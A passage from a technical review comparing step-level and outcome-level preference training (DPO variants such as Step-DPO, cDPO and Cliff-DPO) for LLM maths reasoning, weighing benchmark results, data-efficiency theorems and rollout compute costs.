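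On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.2% after outcome-level DPO. Further training on step pairs raised this to 69.6% without the adjustment, 70.1% with the same adjustment for every pair, and 71.0% with the score-based adjustment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's results followed the same order, at 48.8%, 49.2% and 51.2%. These results favour the score-based adjustment, but the largest difference between step-trained versions of the same model is 12 problems out of 500. The experiment also can't show that step pairs beat outcome-level pairs, because no model got another round of outcome-level DPO instead of the step training.

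### Down to single tokens

If smaller units were what mattered, token-level methods should do best of all. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a loss that works for units of any size:

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_i^w) - \beta \log \rho(y_i^l)\big)\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho(y_i)$ compares the trained model with the reference model on unit $i$, given the text before it. Ordinary DPO treats the whole solution as one unit. With smaller units, each gets its own margin and therefore its own weight in the update.

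Suppose two solutions differ in two steps, and training has already produced a margin of 3 on one step and 0.1 on the other. DPO adds the margins and gives both steps a weight of $\sigma(-3.1) = 0.04$, so training on both nearly stops. If each step is a separate unit, the weights are 0.05 and 0.48, and training continues on the step the model has not yet learned. Smaller units can therefore concentrate training on particular steps even if nobody selects them. However, the loss compares units by position, even where the two solutions are doing different things.

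*Critical Tokens Matter* tests TokenDPO, a token-level method that limits how far the model may drift at each token but treats all tokens alike. Starting from the same SFT models, TokenDPO averaged 71.7% on GSM8K and 30.8% on MATH-500, against 71.3% and 30.5% for DPO. On GSM8K, it scored 2.6 and 3.1 points higher than DPO on the two smaller models but 4.5 points lower on Llama-3-70B.

The paper's own method, cDPO, does select tokens. If the copy of the model trained on correct solutions gives a token the probability $P^+$ and the copy trained on wrong ones gives it $P^-$, the token's score is

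$$s_t = \frac{1}{Z} \cdot \frac{(P^+)^2}{P^-}$$

where $Z$ makes the scores of all possible next tokens add up to one. A low score marks a token as a likely cause of failure. The loss leaves the preferred solution unchanged and gives each token of the rejected solution a weight of $1 - s_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \sum_t (1 - s_t) \log \rho(y_{l,t})\Big)\Big]$$

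The table applies this to three tokens from a wrong solution, assuming that only two tokens are possible at each point.

| Token in the wrong solution | $P^+$ | $P^-$ | $s_t$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "72", where "32" is right | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| "of", after "a quarter" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| "Then", where "Next" would also do | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mistake gets almost full weight and the predictable word almost none, but a harmless choice of wording still gets half.

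These weights also stop shared text from canceling out. An identical opening keeps its full weight in the preferred solution but loses most of it in the rejected one, so training makes the opening more likely, much as an added SFT term would. This may explain part of cDPO's lead over plain DPO, most of which disappears when DPO includes an SFT term. Training with the same weights shuffled among the tokens would show how much of the remaining lead comes from choosing the right tokens.

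Neither cDPO nor the newer token-level method Cliff-DPO was compared with Step-DPO in its own paper's experiments, and scores from different papers can't substitute for a direct comparison.

*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on selection at the token level. It estimates the model's success rate from 64 rollouts before and after each token, and calls the token a "cliff" if the rate drops by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. In one solution, the model writes a second 7 instead of a 3 while factorising 1,092, and most continuations then fail. The paper's training method, Cliff-DPO, applies the DPO loss only to the cliff token and an alternative with a higher success rate. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes an earlier method of building DPO pairs around such decisive tokens.

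Ko and colleagues trained separate models on three types of cliff. At deterministic cliffs, the model is almost certain to write the bad token. At uncertain cliffs, the bad token is the most likely one, but other tokens also have a substantial probability. At sampled-off cliffs, another token was more likely, but the bad one was sampled. Training on uncertain or sampled-off cliffs gave higher accuracy than training on deterministic ones for all three starting models, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GSM1K (a newer set of grade-school problems). Training on deterministic cliffs barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's scores. The unit was always a single token, so its size can't explain the difference.

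The likely reason is that training can hardly change a choice the model is nearly certain of. If an update halves the odds of the bad token, a probability of 0.6 falls to 0.43, but a probability of 0.995 falls only to 0.990. In the experiments, training lowered the average probability of held-out uncertain cliffs by up to 5 percentage points but changed that of deterministic cliffs by at most 0.06 percentage points.

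The tokens that decide whether a solution fails often differ from the mathematical errors. *Critical Tokens Matter* used rollouts to find the first token from which a wrong solution never recovered. In 65% of GSM8K solutions and 87% of MATH solutions, this token differed from the error that people had marked, and it could come before or after the error. Ko and colleagues found that 47% of the solutions with a cliff had more than one, and that 32% still reached the right answer. Finding the first wrong step, as Step-DPO does, is therefore only one way to choose what to train on. ISLA and Cliff-DPO both suggest looking for places where the model is still unsure and the choice of what to write next strongly affects the chance of success.

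## Claims that step-level pairs need less data

If a few steps decide whether a solution succeeds, training on those steps should take fewer examples than training on every step. Setlur and colleagues make the best-known claim of this kind, that step-level DPO is eight times as efficient as SFT on correct solutions. This figure does not compare step-level pairs with outcome-level pairs.

### The eightfold claim

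Setlur and colleagues worked with synthetic problems. They showed GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro a training problem from GSM8K or MATH, asked for a similar new one, and then asked for a worked solution. They removed duplicates and badly formatted text but otherwise assumed that the solutions were right. This gave them sets of 8,000 to 128,000 problems, which they used to train DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B. The main methods were:

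| Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| SFT | The stronger models' solutions |
| Rejection fine-tuning | Up to four correct solutions per problem, sampled from the SFT model |
| Outcome-level DPO | Whole right solutions against whole wrong ones |
| Step-level DPO | Whole right solutions against wrong ones cut at their worst step |

To find the worst step, they estimated the value of every step in a wrong solution, meaning the chance of still reaching the right answer from there. Each step got one trial, which succeeded if any of five rollouts from that step reached the right answer. The estimate is therefore always 1 or 0, and the cut falls at the first step from which all five rollouts fail, which is nearly the "first pit" rule from *Self-Explore*.

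Step-level DPO had a lower error rate than SFT at every dataset size, for both models and on both tests. The DeepSeek-Math curves range from roughly 13% to 29% error on GSM8K and 52% to 61% on MATH, and the Llama2-7B curves from about 35% to 59% and 72% to 86%. On the DeepSeek-Math curves, step-level DPO matches the error rate of SFT with eight times as many problems. Because the largest dataset is only 16 times the size of the smallest, the curves allow just two direct comparisons at that ratio, 8,000 problems against 64,000 and 16,000 against 128,000.

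An eightfold saving in data corresponds to a modest gain in accuracy, because SFT improves slowly with more data. Setlur and colleagues found that SFT error falls in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of synthetic problems. Eight times as many problems multiply the MATH error by $8^{-0.05} = 0.90$, which would lower it from 60% to 54%. The table uses the same formula to convert gains in accuracy into multiples of data.

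| Fall in error (points) | Equivalent data on MATH, from 60% error | Equivalent data on GSM8K, from 25% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 2 | 2.0× | 1.7× |
| 4 | 4.0× | 3.2× |
| 6 | 8.2× | 6.2× |

The multiple is also very sensitive to noise. If the true gain on MATH were 5 points instead of 6, the multiple would be 5.7, and if it were 7 points, it would be 12. In matched comparisons, step-level pairs beat outcome-level pairs by about one point, which by the same conversion is equivalent to about 1.4 times as much data.

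### What the factor of eight leaves out

The factor refers to the number of synthetic problems, not pairs or tokens. Setlur and colleagues sampled eight wrong solutions per problem, so 16,000 problems can produce up to 128,000 pairs. Step-level DPO therefore needs fewer problems and solutions from stronger models, but it may well train on more text than the SFT run it matches.

Part of the gain comes from training on the model's own correct solutions. Rejection fine-tuning, which uses only these, matched SFT on twice as many problems. Even with a single solution per problem, it beat SFT by more than a point. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text like its own. The step-level pairs also use these self-written solutions, so adding wrong solutions accounts for the remaining factor of about four.

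Ordinary DPO did not improve on SFT. On MATH, its results got worse as the number of problems grew, and tuning $\beta$ did not fully prevent this. The experiment therefore can't show how many outcome-level pairs match one step-level pair. A weak baseline is a more likely explanation than that no number of outcome-level pairs is enough, because Pang et al. and Tu et al. both got large gains from such pairs. Setlur et al. note that randomly paired solutions need an extra loss term to work well, and their ordinary DPO run did not include one.

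A more informative baseline pairs each right solution with the wrong one that differs most from it in wording. The step-level run apparently chose its pairs the same way, so the two should differ mainly in where the rejected solution stops. This baseline did better than ordinary DPO but worse than step-level DPO, which is some evidence that cutting the rejected solution short helps.

Setlur and colleagues explain the gain by pointing to spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant steps in solutions that still reach the correct answer. In one of their examples, Betty needs $100 for a wallet. The model doubles this to $200 for no reason, doesn't use the result, and gets the right answer. Training on such a solution also teaches the model the useless step. As the team added more of the model's own solutions to the same problems, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell.

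Rejection fine-tuning on solutions with deliberately inserted spurious steps produced a worse model than SFT, and step-level DPO then raised that model's accuracy by more than 6 points. This supports the idea that step-level pairs can remove unwanted behavior, although outcome-level pairs might have removed some of it too.

### Advantage, and what the theorem covers

Setlur and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect step-level pairs to be efficient. It uses a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage, which is the change in the chance of success when the model takes a particular step. Write $s$ for the problem and the steps so far, $a$ for the next step, $V(s)$ for the chance of success before the step and $Q(s,a)$ for the chance after it. Then

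$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

One of their examples asks for the price of an apple when four apples and three pears cost $25 and seven apples and six pears cost $49. The quickest method is to double the first equation and subtract the second. Suppose the model has written down both equations and reaches the correct answer from there half the time. The numbers below are invented, with $\beta = 0.3$.

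| Next step | Starting probability | Success rate after it | Advantage | Probability after ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the first equation and subtract the second | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.844 |
| Add the two equations | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.135 |
| Guess that a pear costs $5 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.021 |

Adding the equations is correct algebra, but the step has a negative advantage because it makes the model less likely to reach the answer. A step's advantage therefore measures how useful the step is to this model rather than whether it is valid.

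The last column comes from advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own steps and gives each one a weight of $e^{A/\beta}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i e^{A(s_i,a_i)/\beta}\,\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big]$$

The best model for this objective multiplies each step's starting probability by $e^{A/\beta}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the example, this raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.81. By the theorem, DPO has the same optimum if both texts in each pair share a prefix sampled from the starting model and differ in the next step. The rejected step must also come from the starting model, and the method must choose the preferred step with a probability that rises with its advantage over the rejected one.

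The main experiments don't meet these conditions, because they pair a full correct solution with a truncated wrong one that may start differently. So the theorem makes the results more plausible but doesn't predict the curves.

Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much advantage-weighted training improves the starting model. The bound is higher when there are more high-advantage steps to learn from, and lower when rollouts overestimate the advantages. The bound compares the trained model only with the starting model, so it doesn't show that step-level pairs need less data than outcome-level ones.

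One smaller experiment does use pairs with shared prefixes, much as the theorem requires. A 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2 receives a shuffled list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Only the first move is hard, because the model can copy the rest from the list. Under SFT, the model tends to memorise the first move for each training graph, which doesn't help on new graphs.

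Step-level DPO sharply reduced the error on new graphs when it started from an SFT model trained for 60 or 200 updates, but made no difference when it started after 580. By then the model had memorised the training graphs, so rollouts succeeded from nearly every step and couldn't be used to identify which choice mattered. Any saving in data therefore depends on starting step-level DPO before the model has memorised its training problems.

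### Ten thousand pairs and 12% of the tokens

Lai and colleagues report that 10,000 pairs and fewer than 500 updates were enough for Step-DPO to raise MATH accuracy by nearly 3 points on models with more than 70 billion parameters.

That is a small dataset, but outcome-level training can also work with few pairs. Tu and colleagues apparently used one pair per MATH training problem in their first round, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 10 points on MATH-500. The two results come from different models and tests, so they don't show which kind of pair is more efficient. A gain from 10,000 step-level pairs is therefore not enough evidence that step-level pairs need less data.

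Zhao and colleagues report that ISLA does better than DPO in a direct comparison, with 12% of the tokens. That figure covers only the preferred text, although the paper's published summary gives it as 12% of the "training tokens". The rejected text is probably much shorter too.

The saving applies to training, not to data collection. ISLA still needs a complete reference solution to every problem, plus rollouts to choose among the steps, so a laboratory that is short of worked solutions would save nothing.

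Much of the DPO data may also have been redundant, because training Qwen2.5-7B on randomly chosen steps, with 12% of the tokens, came within half a point of DPO. DPO on a random 12% of the whole solutions might have come close too. Without that run, it is hard to tell how much of the saving in data comes from using steps.

Lu and colleagues' experiment is closer to a test of data efficiency, because it measures the effect of adding more pairs of each kind. Extra shared-prefix pairs helped more than extra outcome-level pairs from the same questions in all eight cases, so outcome-level pairs may stop adding new information sooner when the set of problems is fixed. Measuring data efficiency directly would require training models on several amounts of each kind of pair, with a well-tuned loss for each kind, and finding the amounts that produce the same accuracy.

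### Why outcomes may be enough in theory

A more general question is how much more data a learner needs if it sees only the outcome of each solution and not a score for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the extra data needed grows at most polynomially with the number of steps.

Their learner fits a score for each step so that the scores in a solution add up to its total reward, then trains on those scores as if someone had supplied them. Let $H$ be the number of steps, $n$ the number of solutions, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of scoring rules the learner considers and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. The error in estimating how well any model would perform is at most a constant times

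$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$n$ must grow in proportion to $H^3$ to keep this bound fixed as solutions get longer. Doubling the number of steps could therefore require up to eight times as many solutions, but this is an upper limit, and fewer may be enough.

For a ten-step solution, a polynomial factor of $H$ means 10 times as much data, and a factor of $H^2$ means 100 times. Theorists call these factors mild because they grow far more slowly than $2^H$, but they could still make the data much more expensive. The eightfold gain would therefore be compatible with the theorem even if Setlur and colleagues had measured it against good outcome-level training.

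The theorem also assumes that one of the scoring rules in $\mathcal{R}$ is exactly right and that the data cover the steps a better model would take. $C$ measures that coverage. It is the largest ratio of how often the better model takes a step from a given state to how often the model that produced the data takes it.

The size of $C$ depends on what counts as the same state. Suppose each of ten steps can be done in two valid ways. The better model chooses the first way 90% of the time, and the model that produced the data chooses it 45% of the time. If both ways lead to the same state, $C$ is 2. If the state is the exact text so far, as it is for a language model, the ratio between the two models' probabilities can double at every step, and $C$ reaches $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. So the guarantee is strong only if the learner can treat differently worded reasoning as equivalent.

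Jia and colleagues extend the result to preference pairs and DPO, assuming the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also show that if a learner can run rollouts, the advantages under any model can serve as ideal step rewards, while the values $Q$ may not. For example, suppose a problem starts with a 0.5 chance of success. One solution fails with step values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, and another succeeds with step values of 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Both sets of values add up to 1.8, but the advantages add up to −0.5 for the failure and +0.5 for the success.

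*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason why outcomes can teach a model about steps. It considers a model that reads a solution, writes out its reasoning and predicts whether the answer is right. If the model predicts well, its reasoning must contain information about which steps are correct, provided that superficial features of the solution don't reveal the outcome and that the correctness of the steps largely determines it. The second condition fails when solutions with wrong steps often reach the right answer.

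*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves another theorem, which doesn't favor step-level pairs over outcome-level pairs. For certain simple models that write one of two tokens at a time, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on solution length if the learner sees every intermediate token rather than only the final answer. Outcome-level pairs already show the learner complete solutions, so both kinds of pair have that benefit.

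### Two results in favour of step labels

In 2026, two researchers argued that step labels save data. Guo (2026), in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, puts the saving at a factor of about $n/\ln n$ for solutions with $n$ steps, or 6.7 for 20 steps. The result applies to training a verifier to judge solutions, not a model to write them. It also requires that different models can give the same answers through different reasoning. Otherwise, step labels add no information beyond the final answer.

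This doesn't contradict the theorem from Jia and colleagues, because $n/\ln n$ grows more slowly than $n$ and is therefore within a polynomial factor. The proof is less convincing. With $T$ training examples, its bounds on the two verifiers' errors differ by a factor of only $\ln T / \ln(T/n)$. For 20 steps and 100,000 examples, that is about 1.35, so the bounds as printed don't establish the factor of 6.7 that $n/\ln n$ gives. Guo also acknowledges that the bounds are too loose to predict how many examples a real model needs.

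The experimental evidence is stronger. On MATH, a verifier trained only on outcome labels needed 4.8 times as many examples to reach an error of 15% as one trained on step labels. The formula predicts 5.4 times as many for solutions of average length, or 4.1 after allowing for mistakes in the step labels.

However, an example with step labels contains one label per step. The average solution had 14.3 steps, so the step-trained verifier used about three times as many labels in total. The formula implies that with $n$ labels per example and $n/\ln n$ times fewer examples, the total number of labels rises by a factor of $\ln n$. Whether that counts as needing less data depends on whether solutions or labels are harder to get.

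In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) proves a much larger separation. Emadi models reasoning as a chain of abstract states, such as "valid so far", and assumes that each later step makes good and bad early steps harder to tell apart. If each step keeps a fraction $\eta$ of the signal, the number of solutions needed to judge a step from outcomes alone grows exponentially with the step's distance from the answer. Emadi notes that the coverage condition in Jia and colleagues' theorem fails here because $C$ also grows exponentially.

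In simplified form, judging a step $k$ steps before the answer takes about $\eta^{-k}/\Delta^2$ solutions, where $\Delta^2$ is the strength of the original signal. The table uses $\Delta^2 = 0.2$, a value from one of Emadi's manufacturing examples.

| Steps before the answer | $\eta = 0.85$ | $\eta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | 1,280 |
| 20 | 129 | 5.2 million |
| 50 | 17,000 | Over a quadrillion |

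Outcome-level pairs would be enough for GSM8K problems, which take 2 to 8 steps, at either value of $\eta$. For long proofs, they might not work at all if $\eta$ is low. Sampling at a higher temperature lowers $\eta$, because more varied continuations make it harder to trace a result back to an early step.

The exponential data requirement may matter less for accuracy than for judging steps. If good and bad early steps lead to correct answers almost equally often, choosing a bad one barely lowers the model's current accuracy. But as the model gets better at finishing its solutions, those early steps could start to determine whether the answer is correct.

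## What step-level pairs cost to make

An outcome-level pair needs a few sampled solutions and an answer key, while a step-level pair may also need dozens of rollouts or a label from GPT-4. When a comparison uses the same number of each, the step-level data therefore costs more to make, which could explain part of its lead. A developer with a fixed budget might gain as much by making more or better outcome-level pairs.

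### A budget for one problem

Setlur and colleagues took 8 wrong solutions to each problem and ran 5 rollouts from every step to find where each solution failed. If each solution has 6 steps, this takes 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 rollouts per problem.

A rollout generates only the steps that remain, which is five after step 1, one after step 5, and none after step 6. The average is 2.5 steps out of 6, so the 240 rollouts contain about as much text as 100 full solutions. An outcome-level pipeline that samples 16 or 32 solutions to each problem and checks the final answers generates about a sixth or a third as much text.

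With $M$ wrong solutions, $H$ steps in each and $k$ rollouts per step, the cost in full solutions is

$$\frac{M\,k\,(H-1)}{2}$$

The table gives this cost for $M = 8$.

| Steps per solution | 1 rollout per step | 5 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 40 | 256 |
| 6 | 20 | 100 | 640 |
| 12 | 44 | 220 | 1,408 |
| 24 | 92 | 460 | 2,944 |

The compute needed rises faster than the table suggests, because solutions with more steps are also longer. A 12-step solution has about twice as much text as a 6-step one, so going from 6 steps to 12 multiplies the number of generated tokens by 4.4. Rollout compute therefore grows roughly with the square of a solution's length, while the compute for sampling whole solutions grows in proportion to length.

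Developers who only need the first step from which every rollout fails can avoid much of this computation. They can test the steps in order, move on as soon as one rollout succeeds, and stop at the first step where all five fail. If that is step 3, and rollouts from steps 1 and 2 succeed half the time, testing eight solutions takes about as much computation as generating 43 full solutions, down from 100.

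Token-level methods can require far more computation. Ko and colleagues estimated success rates before and after each token, using 64 rollouts for each estimate. Doing this for every token of one 200-token solution would generate as much text as 6,400 full solutions.

### What the published pipelines spend

The next table compares five pipelines. The last column gives a rough estimate of the additional sampling per pair, measured in full solutions. It assumes that every solution has six steps and that continuations start halfway through on average. It also uses two invented percentages: 20% of Step-DPO's continuations reach the right answer, and 30% of Step-Controlled DPO's reach a wrong one.

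| Pipeline | Solutions sampled per problem | Source of the step information | Additional sampling per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO (Lai and colleagues) | No figure in the main text | GPT-4 or a person finds the first error, and the model continues from just before it | 2.5, plus the labelling |
| Step-Controlled DPO (Lu and colleagues) | Up to 100 | The model continues a right solution at a raised temperature until it goes wrong | 1.7 |
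| *Self-Explore* (Hwang and colleagues) | 100 | 4 rollouts per step | Up to 10 |
| Step-level DPO (Setlur and colleagues) | 100 | 5 rollouts per step | Up to 12.5 |
| Full-Step-DPO (Xu and colleagues) | 32 | A scorer trained on another 32 solutions per problem | 2, plus training the scorer |

Tree search, which explores many branches from each step, is another source of pairs and usually a more expensive one.

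Step-DPO needs little sampling once it has a wrong solution, because GPT-4 replaces the rollouts, but finding wrong solutions takes more. Lai and colleagues started with about 75,000 worked examples left over from SFT, added part of AQuA, a collection of algebra problems, and ended up with 10,000 pairs. If the model answered each leftover problem once, the team sampled more than seven solutions for every pair it kept. But an outcome-level pipeline also has to find wrong solutions, and it then needs a complete correct solution, which is usually harder to get than a correct ending to a partial one.

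The GPT-4 labels were probably cheap as well. Setlur and colleagues spent about $3,000 on OpenAI credits for their synthetic problems and solutions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five sixths of these, or about 107,000 in the largest set, so each cost roughly 3 cents. At a similar price, finding the first error in 10,000 solutions would cost about $300.

Step-Controlled DPO may even have been cheaper than its outcome-level baseline. Lu and colleagues stopped sampling solutions to a question once they had one right and one wrong. If the model is right with probability $p$, and ignoring the limit of 100 attempts, this takes on average

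$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - 1$$

solutions, which is 3 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 10 when $p$ is 0.1. A shared-prefix pair reuses the right solution and needs only a wrong ending. On easy questions, wrong endings are rare at ordinary temperatures, so raising the temperature also saves sampling. In a preliminary test, the model's accuracy was fairly stable up to a temperature of 1 and fell above it. The paper doesn't give the total number of attempts, but a larger sampling budget is an unlikely explanation for this method's lead.

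Hwang and colleagues gave the step-level side a clearer advantage. Both sides started with the same 100 solutions per problem, but only the step-level side got rollouts. They used the rollouts to find the pit, and those that succeeded from the point just before it also became the preferred endings.

Mistral-7B scored no higher with 32 rollouts per step than with 4. This is surprising, because the number of rollouts changes which steps count as pits, the steps from which every sampled rollout fails. If a rollout from a given step has a 10% chance of succeeding, there is a 66% chance that four rollouts all fail, but only a 3% chance that 32 do. Finding steps that usually lead to failure seems to matter more than finding steps that always do.

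Running rollouts from more steps may be a better use of compute. Setlur and colleagues tried a fuller version of their method that also runs rollouts from the steps of correct solutions and rejects steps with a low chance of success. Its error on MATH was lower at every dataset size they tested, but it also created more pairs, so the gain may come partly from the additional training data.

The whole study took about 1,000 hours on clusters of eight H100s, or about 8,000 GPU-hours. That total includes all the training and sampling, so it doesn't show how much compute went into making the step-level pairs.

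### Step scores without rollouts

Xu and colleagues give the most useful compute figure. Making the training data for their scorer took 8.5 A100 GPU-hours. They sampled 32 solutions to each of about 10,000 problems, or about 38,000 solutions per GPU-hour. At that rate, the rollout budget of 100 full solutions per problem would take about 27 A100 GPU-hours for the same problems. That is a small amount for a research group, but a bigger model or solutions that run to thousands of tokens would need much more.

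Sampling grows with $M \times N \times K$ when $N$ rollouts are run from each of $K$ steps in $M$ solutions. Labelling every step by its solution's final answer reduces this to $M$. This shortcut reduced accuracy only slightly, since extra rollouts changed the results by only about a point when the scorer picked the best of 15 solutions.

The scorer also did slightly better than Math-Shepherd, a process reward model that another team trained on rollouts. When choosing the best of eight solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, it reached 84.3% on GSM8K and 33.2% on MATH, compared with 82.4% and 32.6% for Math-Shepherd. Xu and colleagues note that the two scorers started from different models and used different training data, so this doesn't show that rollouts are useless.

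Both tests measure how well a scorer selects among finished solutions. A scorer can do that well while scoring individual steps inaccurately, so rollouts may still be worth the compute when the scores are used for preference training. Training several models with Full-Step-DPO, each with a scorer based on a different number of rollouts, would test this directly.

### Counting the training as well

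Step-level pairs save some computation during training. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating one, because the backward pass, which computes the parameter updates, takes about twice as much as the forward pass.

The next table applies this to the settings that Setlur and colleagues used, with three passes over the data. It assumes that each problem has eight pairs, that wrong solutions come from the 100 samples, and that the rejected solutions in step-level pairs stop halfway on average. The unit is the arithmetic needed to generate one full solution. The table omits the small amount of compute needed to run the reference model.

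| | Outcome-level | Step-level |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling solutions | 100 | 100 |
| Rollouts | 0 | 100 |
| Training | 144 | 108 |
| Total | 244 | 308 |

By this estimate, the step-level run needs about 26% more compute overall, although its sampling takes twice as much. The gap in GPU-hours is probably wider, because generating text one token at a time uses the hardware less efficiently than training does.

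A smaller outcome-level run that samples 32 solutions and trains on one pair per problem would take 32 + 18 = 50 units, about a sixth of the step-level total. A developer deciding whether to use step-level pairs therefore needs to know how much compute the outcome-level baseline used, which papers rarely report.

### What the extra spending buys

Extra resources can provide more attempts at hard problems, knowledge from a stronger model, or a better choice of pairs, but none of these benefits is unique to step-level training.

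Extra attempts help most on problems that a model rarely solves. If it succeeds 2% of the time, 32 samples have a 48% chance of including the correct solution that a pair requires. Another 100 samples raise the chance to 93%. Rollouts also give the model more chances to succeed, and some start from a good prefix, where success is more likely.

An outcome-level run could also use these rollouts, since each one, joined to the steps before it, is a complete solution with a final answer. The 240 rollouts in the worked budget therefore provide 240 more solutions for outcome-level pairs. Many share their opening steps, so they are less varied than fresh samples, but they require no extra sampling. In *Self-Explore*, the step-level run got its preferred endings from rollouts, while the outcome-level run kept its original pairs. Giving both runs the full pool of solutions would have been fairer.

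A stronger model's knowledge may help two of the methods in the pipeline table. Full-Step-DPO apparently used a scorer built from Qwen2-7B-SFT for all its starting models, two of which were much weaker at mathematics. Step-DPO used GPT-4, which can recognise a mistake that the model in training would repeat in every rollout. GPT-4's label carries little information, because picking the first wrong step out of six conveys at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a right-or-wrong verdict on the final answer. Those few bits could still be valuable because they locate the mistake. GPT-4 may also have removed preferred steps that were wrong but led to the right answer, which the answer key can't detect.

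A comparison could remove the advantage Step-DPO gets from GPT-4 by giving the outcome-level run the same number of GPT-4 calls, for example to discard preferred solutions that contain a wrong step. Alternatively, Step-DPO could use rollouts instead of GPT-4 to find the errors. For the 5,000 pairs in the comparison by Lai and colleagues, four rollouts per step would produce about as much text as 50,000 full solutions. Generating it would take less than two A100-hours at the speed Xu and colleagues achieved with the same 7-billion-parameter model.

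The limited evidence suggests that GPT-4's knowledge isn't essential. In *Self-Explore*, single-step pairs labelled by rollouts led on MATH by almost the same margin as Step-DPO. Zhao and colleagues found that process reward models trained on human labels chose steps no better than rollouts did. But these experiments used different models and data from Step-DPO, so they can't show how much of Step-DPO's lead came from GPT-4.

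A method can also choose better pairs without changing their form. Hwang and colleagues dropped wrong solutions in which they found no pit, reasoning that the model could still have solved the problem from every step. The outcome-level run kept those solutions. Dropping them from that run too would show whether the gain came from cutting solutions short or from removing the least informative ones. An outcome-level run could also use the rollout results to choose which whole solutions to reject. Tu and colleagues gained about one point on average, similar to the usual step-level lead, by rejecting wrong solutions that a process reward model had scored highly.

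The four comparisons with outcome-level DPO differ in which of these advantages they give the step-level side:

| Comparison | More sampling | Stronger labeller | Extra filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Probably not | Yes | Perhaps, of the preferred steps |
| Lu and colleagues | Probably not | No | No |
| Hwang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Setlur and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

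Step-Controlled DPO's small but consistent lead is the hardest of these results to explain by spending.

### Spending the same amount on outcome-level pairs

A search found no studies that compare step-level and outcome-level training using the same total compute. There is some evidence on how much outcome-level training gains from a larger sampling budget, but it doesn't settle how the two methods would compare.

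Sampling more solutions per problem brings harder problems into the training data, and with them more mistaken labels. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) analyses outcome-level DPO in which a problem enters the training data once at least one of $N$ sampled solutions passes the answer check. Problems that enter only because of the last few samples have a pass rate of about $1/N$, so a larger share of their solutions labelled correct may have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

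Suppose 1% of solutions with faulty reasoning still end in the right answer. If one in eight solutions to a problem passes, about 7% of the passing solutions are faulty. The share rises to 31% if one in 32 passes, and every passing solution could be faulty if only one in 100 passes. The additional samples are therefore less useful than the first ones unless something better than an answer key checks them.

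Rollouts have the same weakness. If 1% of rollouts from a hopeless step reach the right answer by luck, five rollouts will make that step look acceptable 5% of the time, and 32 rollouts will 28% of the time. This may be one reason more rollouts didn't help in *Self-Explore*.

Improving the quality of samples can help more than increasing their number. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that adding high-quality responses to the data makes more good responses available to the trained model, and that sampling again from the updated model helps further. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared rules for choosing pairs and reached the same conclusions with 400 samples per prompt as with 200, though it reports win rates between responses rather than accuracy in mathematics.

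The best use of a larger outcome-level budget is probably a second round of training. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, a second round with newly sampled pairs raised GSM8K accuracy by 4.9 points, far more than doubling the pairs in one round did. That gain is larger than *Self-Explore*'s 3.6-point lead over outcome-level DPO on the same test, though the models differed. A step-level method that doubles the sampling should therefore have to beat two rounds of outcome-level training rather than one round with the same number of pairs.

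## Stronger models, larger datasets and unfamiliar problems

A one-point lead for step-level over outcome-level pairs matters more if it grows with the model and the data, and less if it disappears on new kinds of problem. Papers often assess this using the gain over the starting model rather than the lead. In the 5,000-pair comparison by Lai and colleagues, for example, Step-DPO raised the larger model's score by 2.4 points, but its lead over DPO was only 1.6. If larger models learn more from any kind of pair, the gain can grow while the lead stays the same.

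### Larger models and more accurate ones

Larger models gained more from Step-DPO. The table shows the results Lai and colleagues report for their main training runs. The fourth column gives the MATH gain as a share of the problems the starting model got wrong.

| Starting model | MATH before (%) | Gain on MATH (points) | Share of MATH errors removed | Gain on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
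| DeepSeekMath-RL (7B) | 51.7 | 1.5 | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT (7B) | 52.9 | 1.2 | 2.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8 | 1.0 | 2.2% | 0.3 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-SFT | 54.9 | 2.0 | 4.4% | 0.9 |
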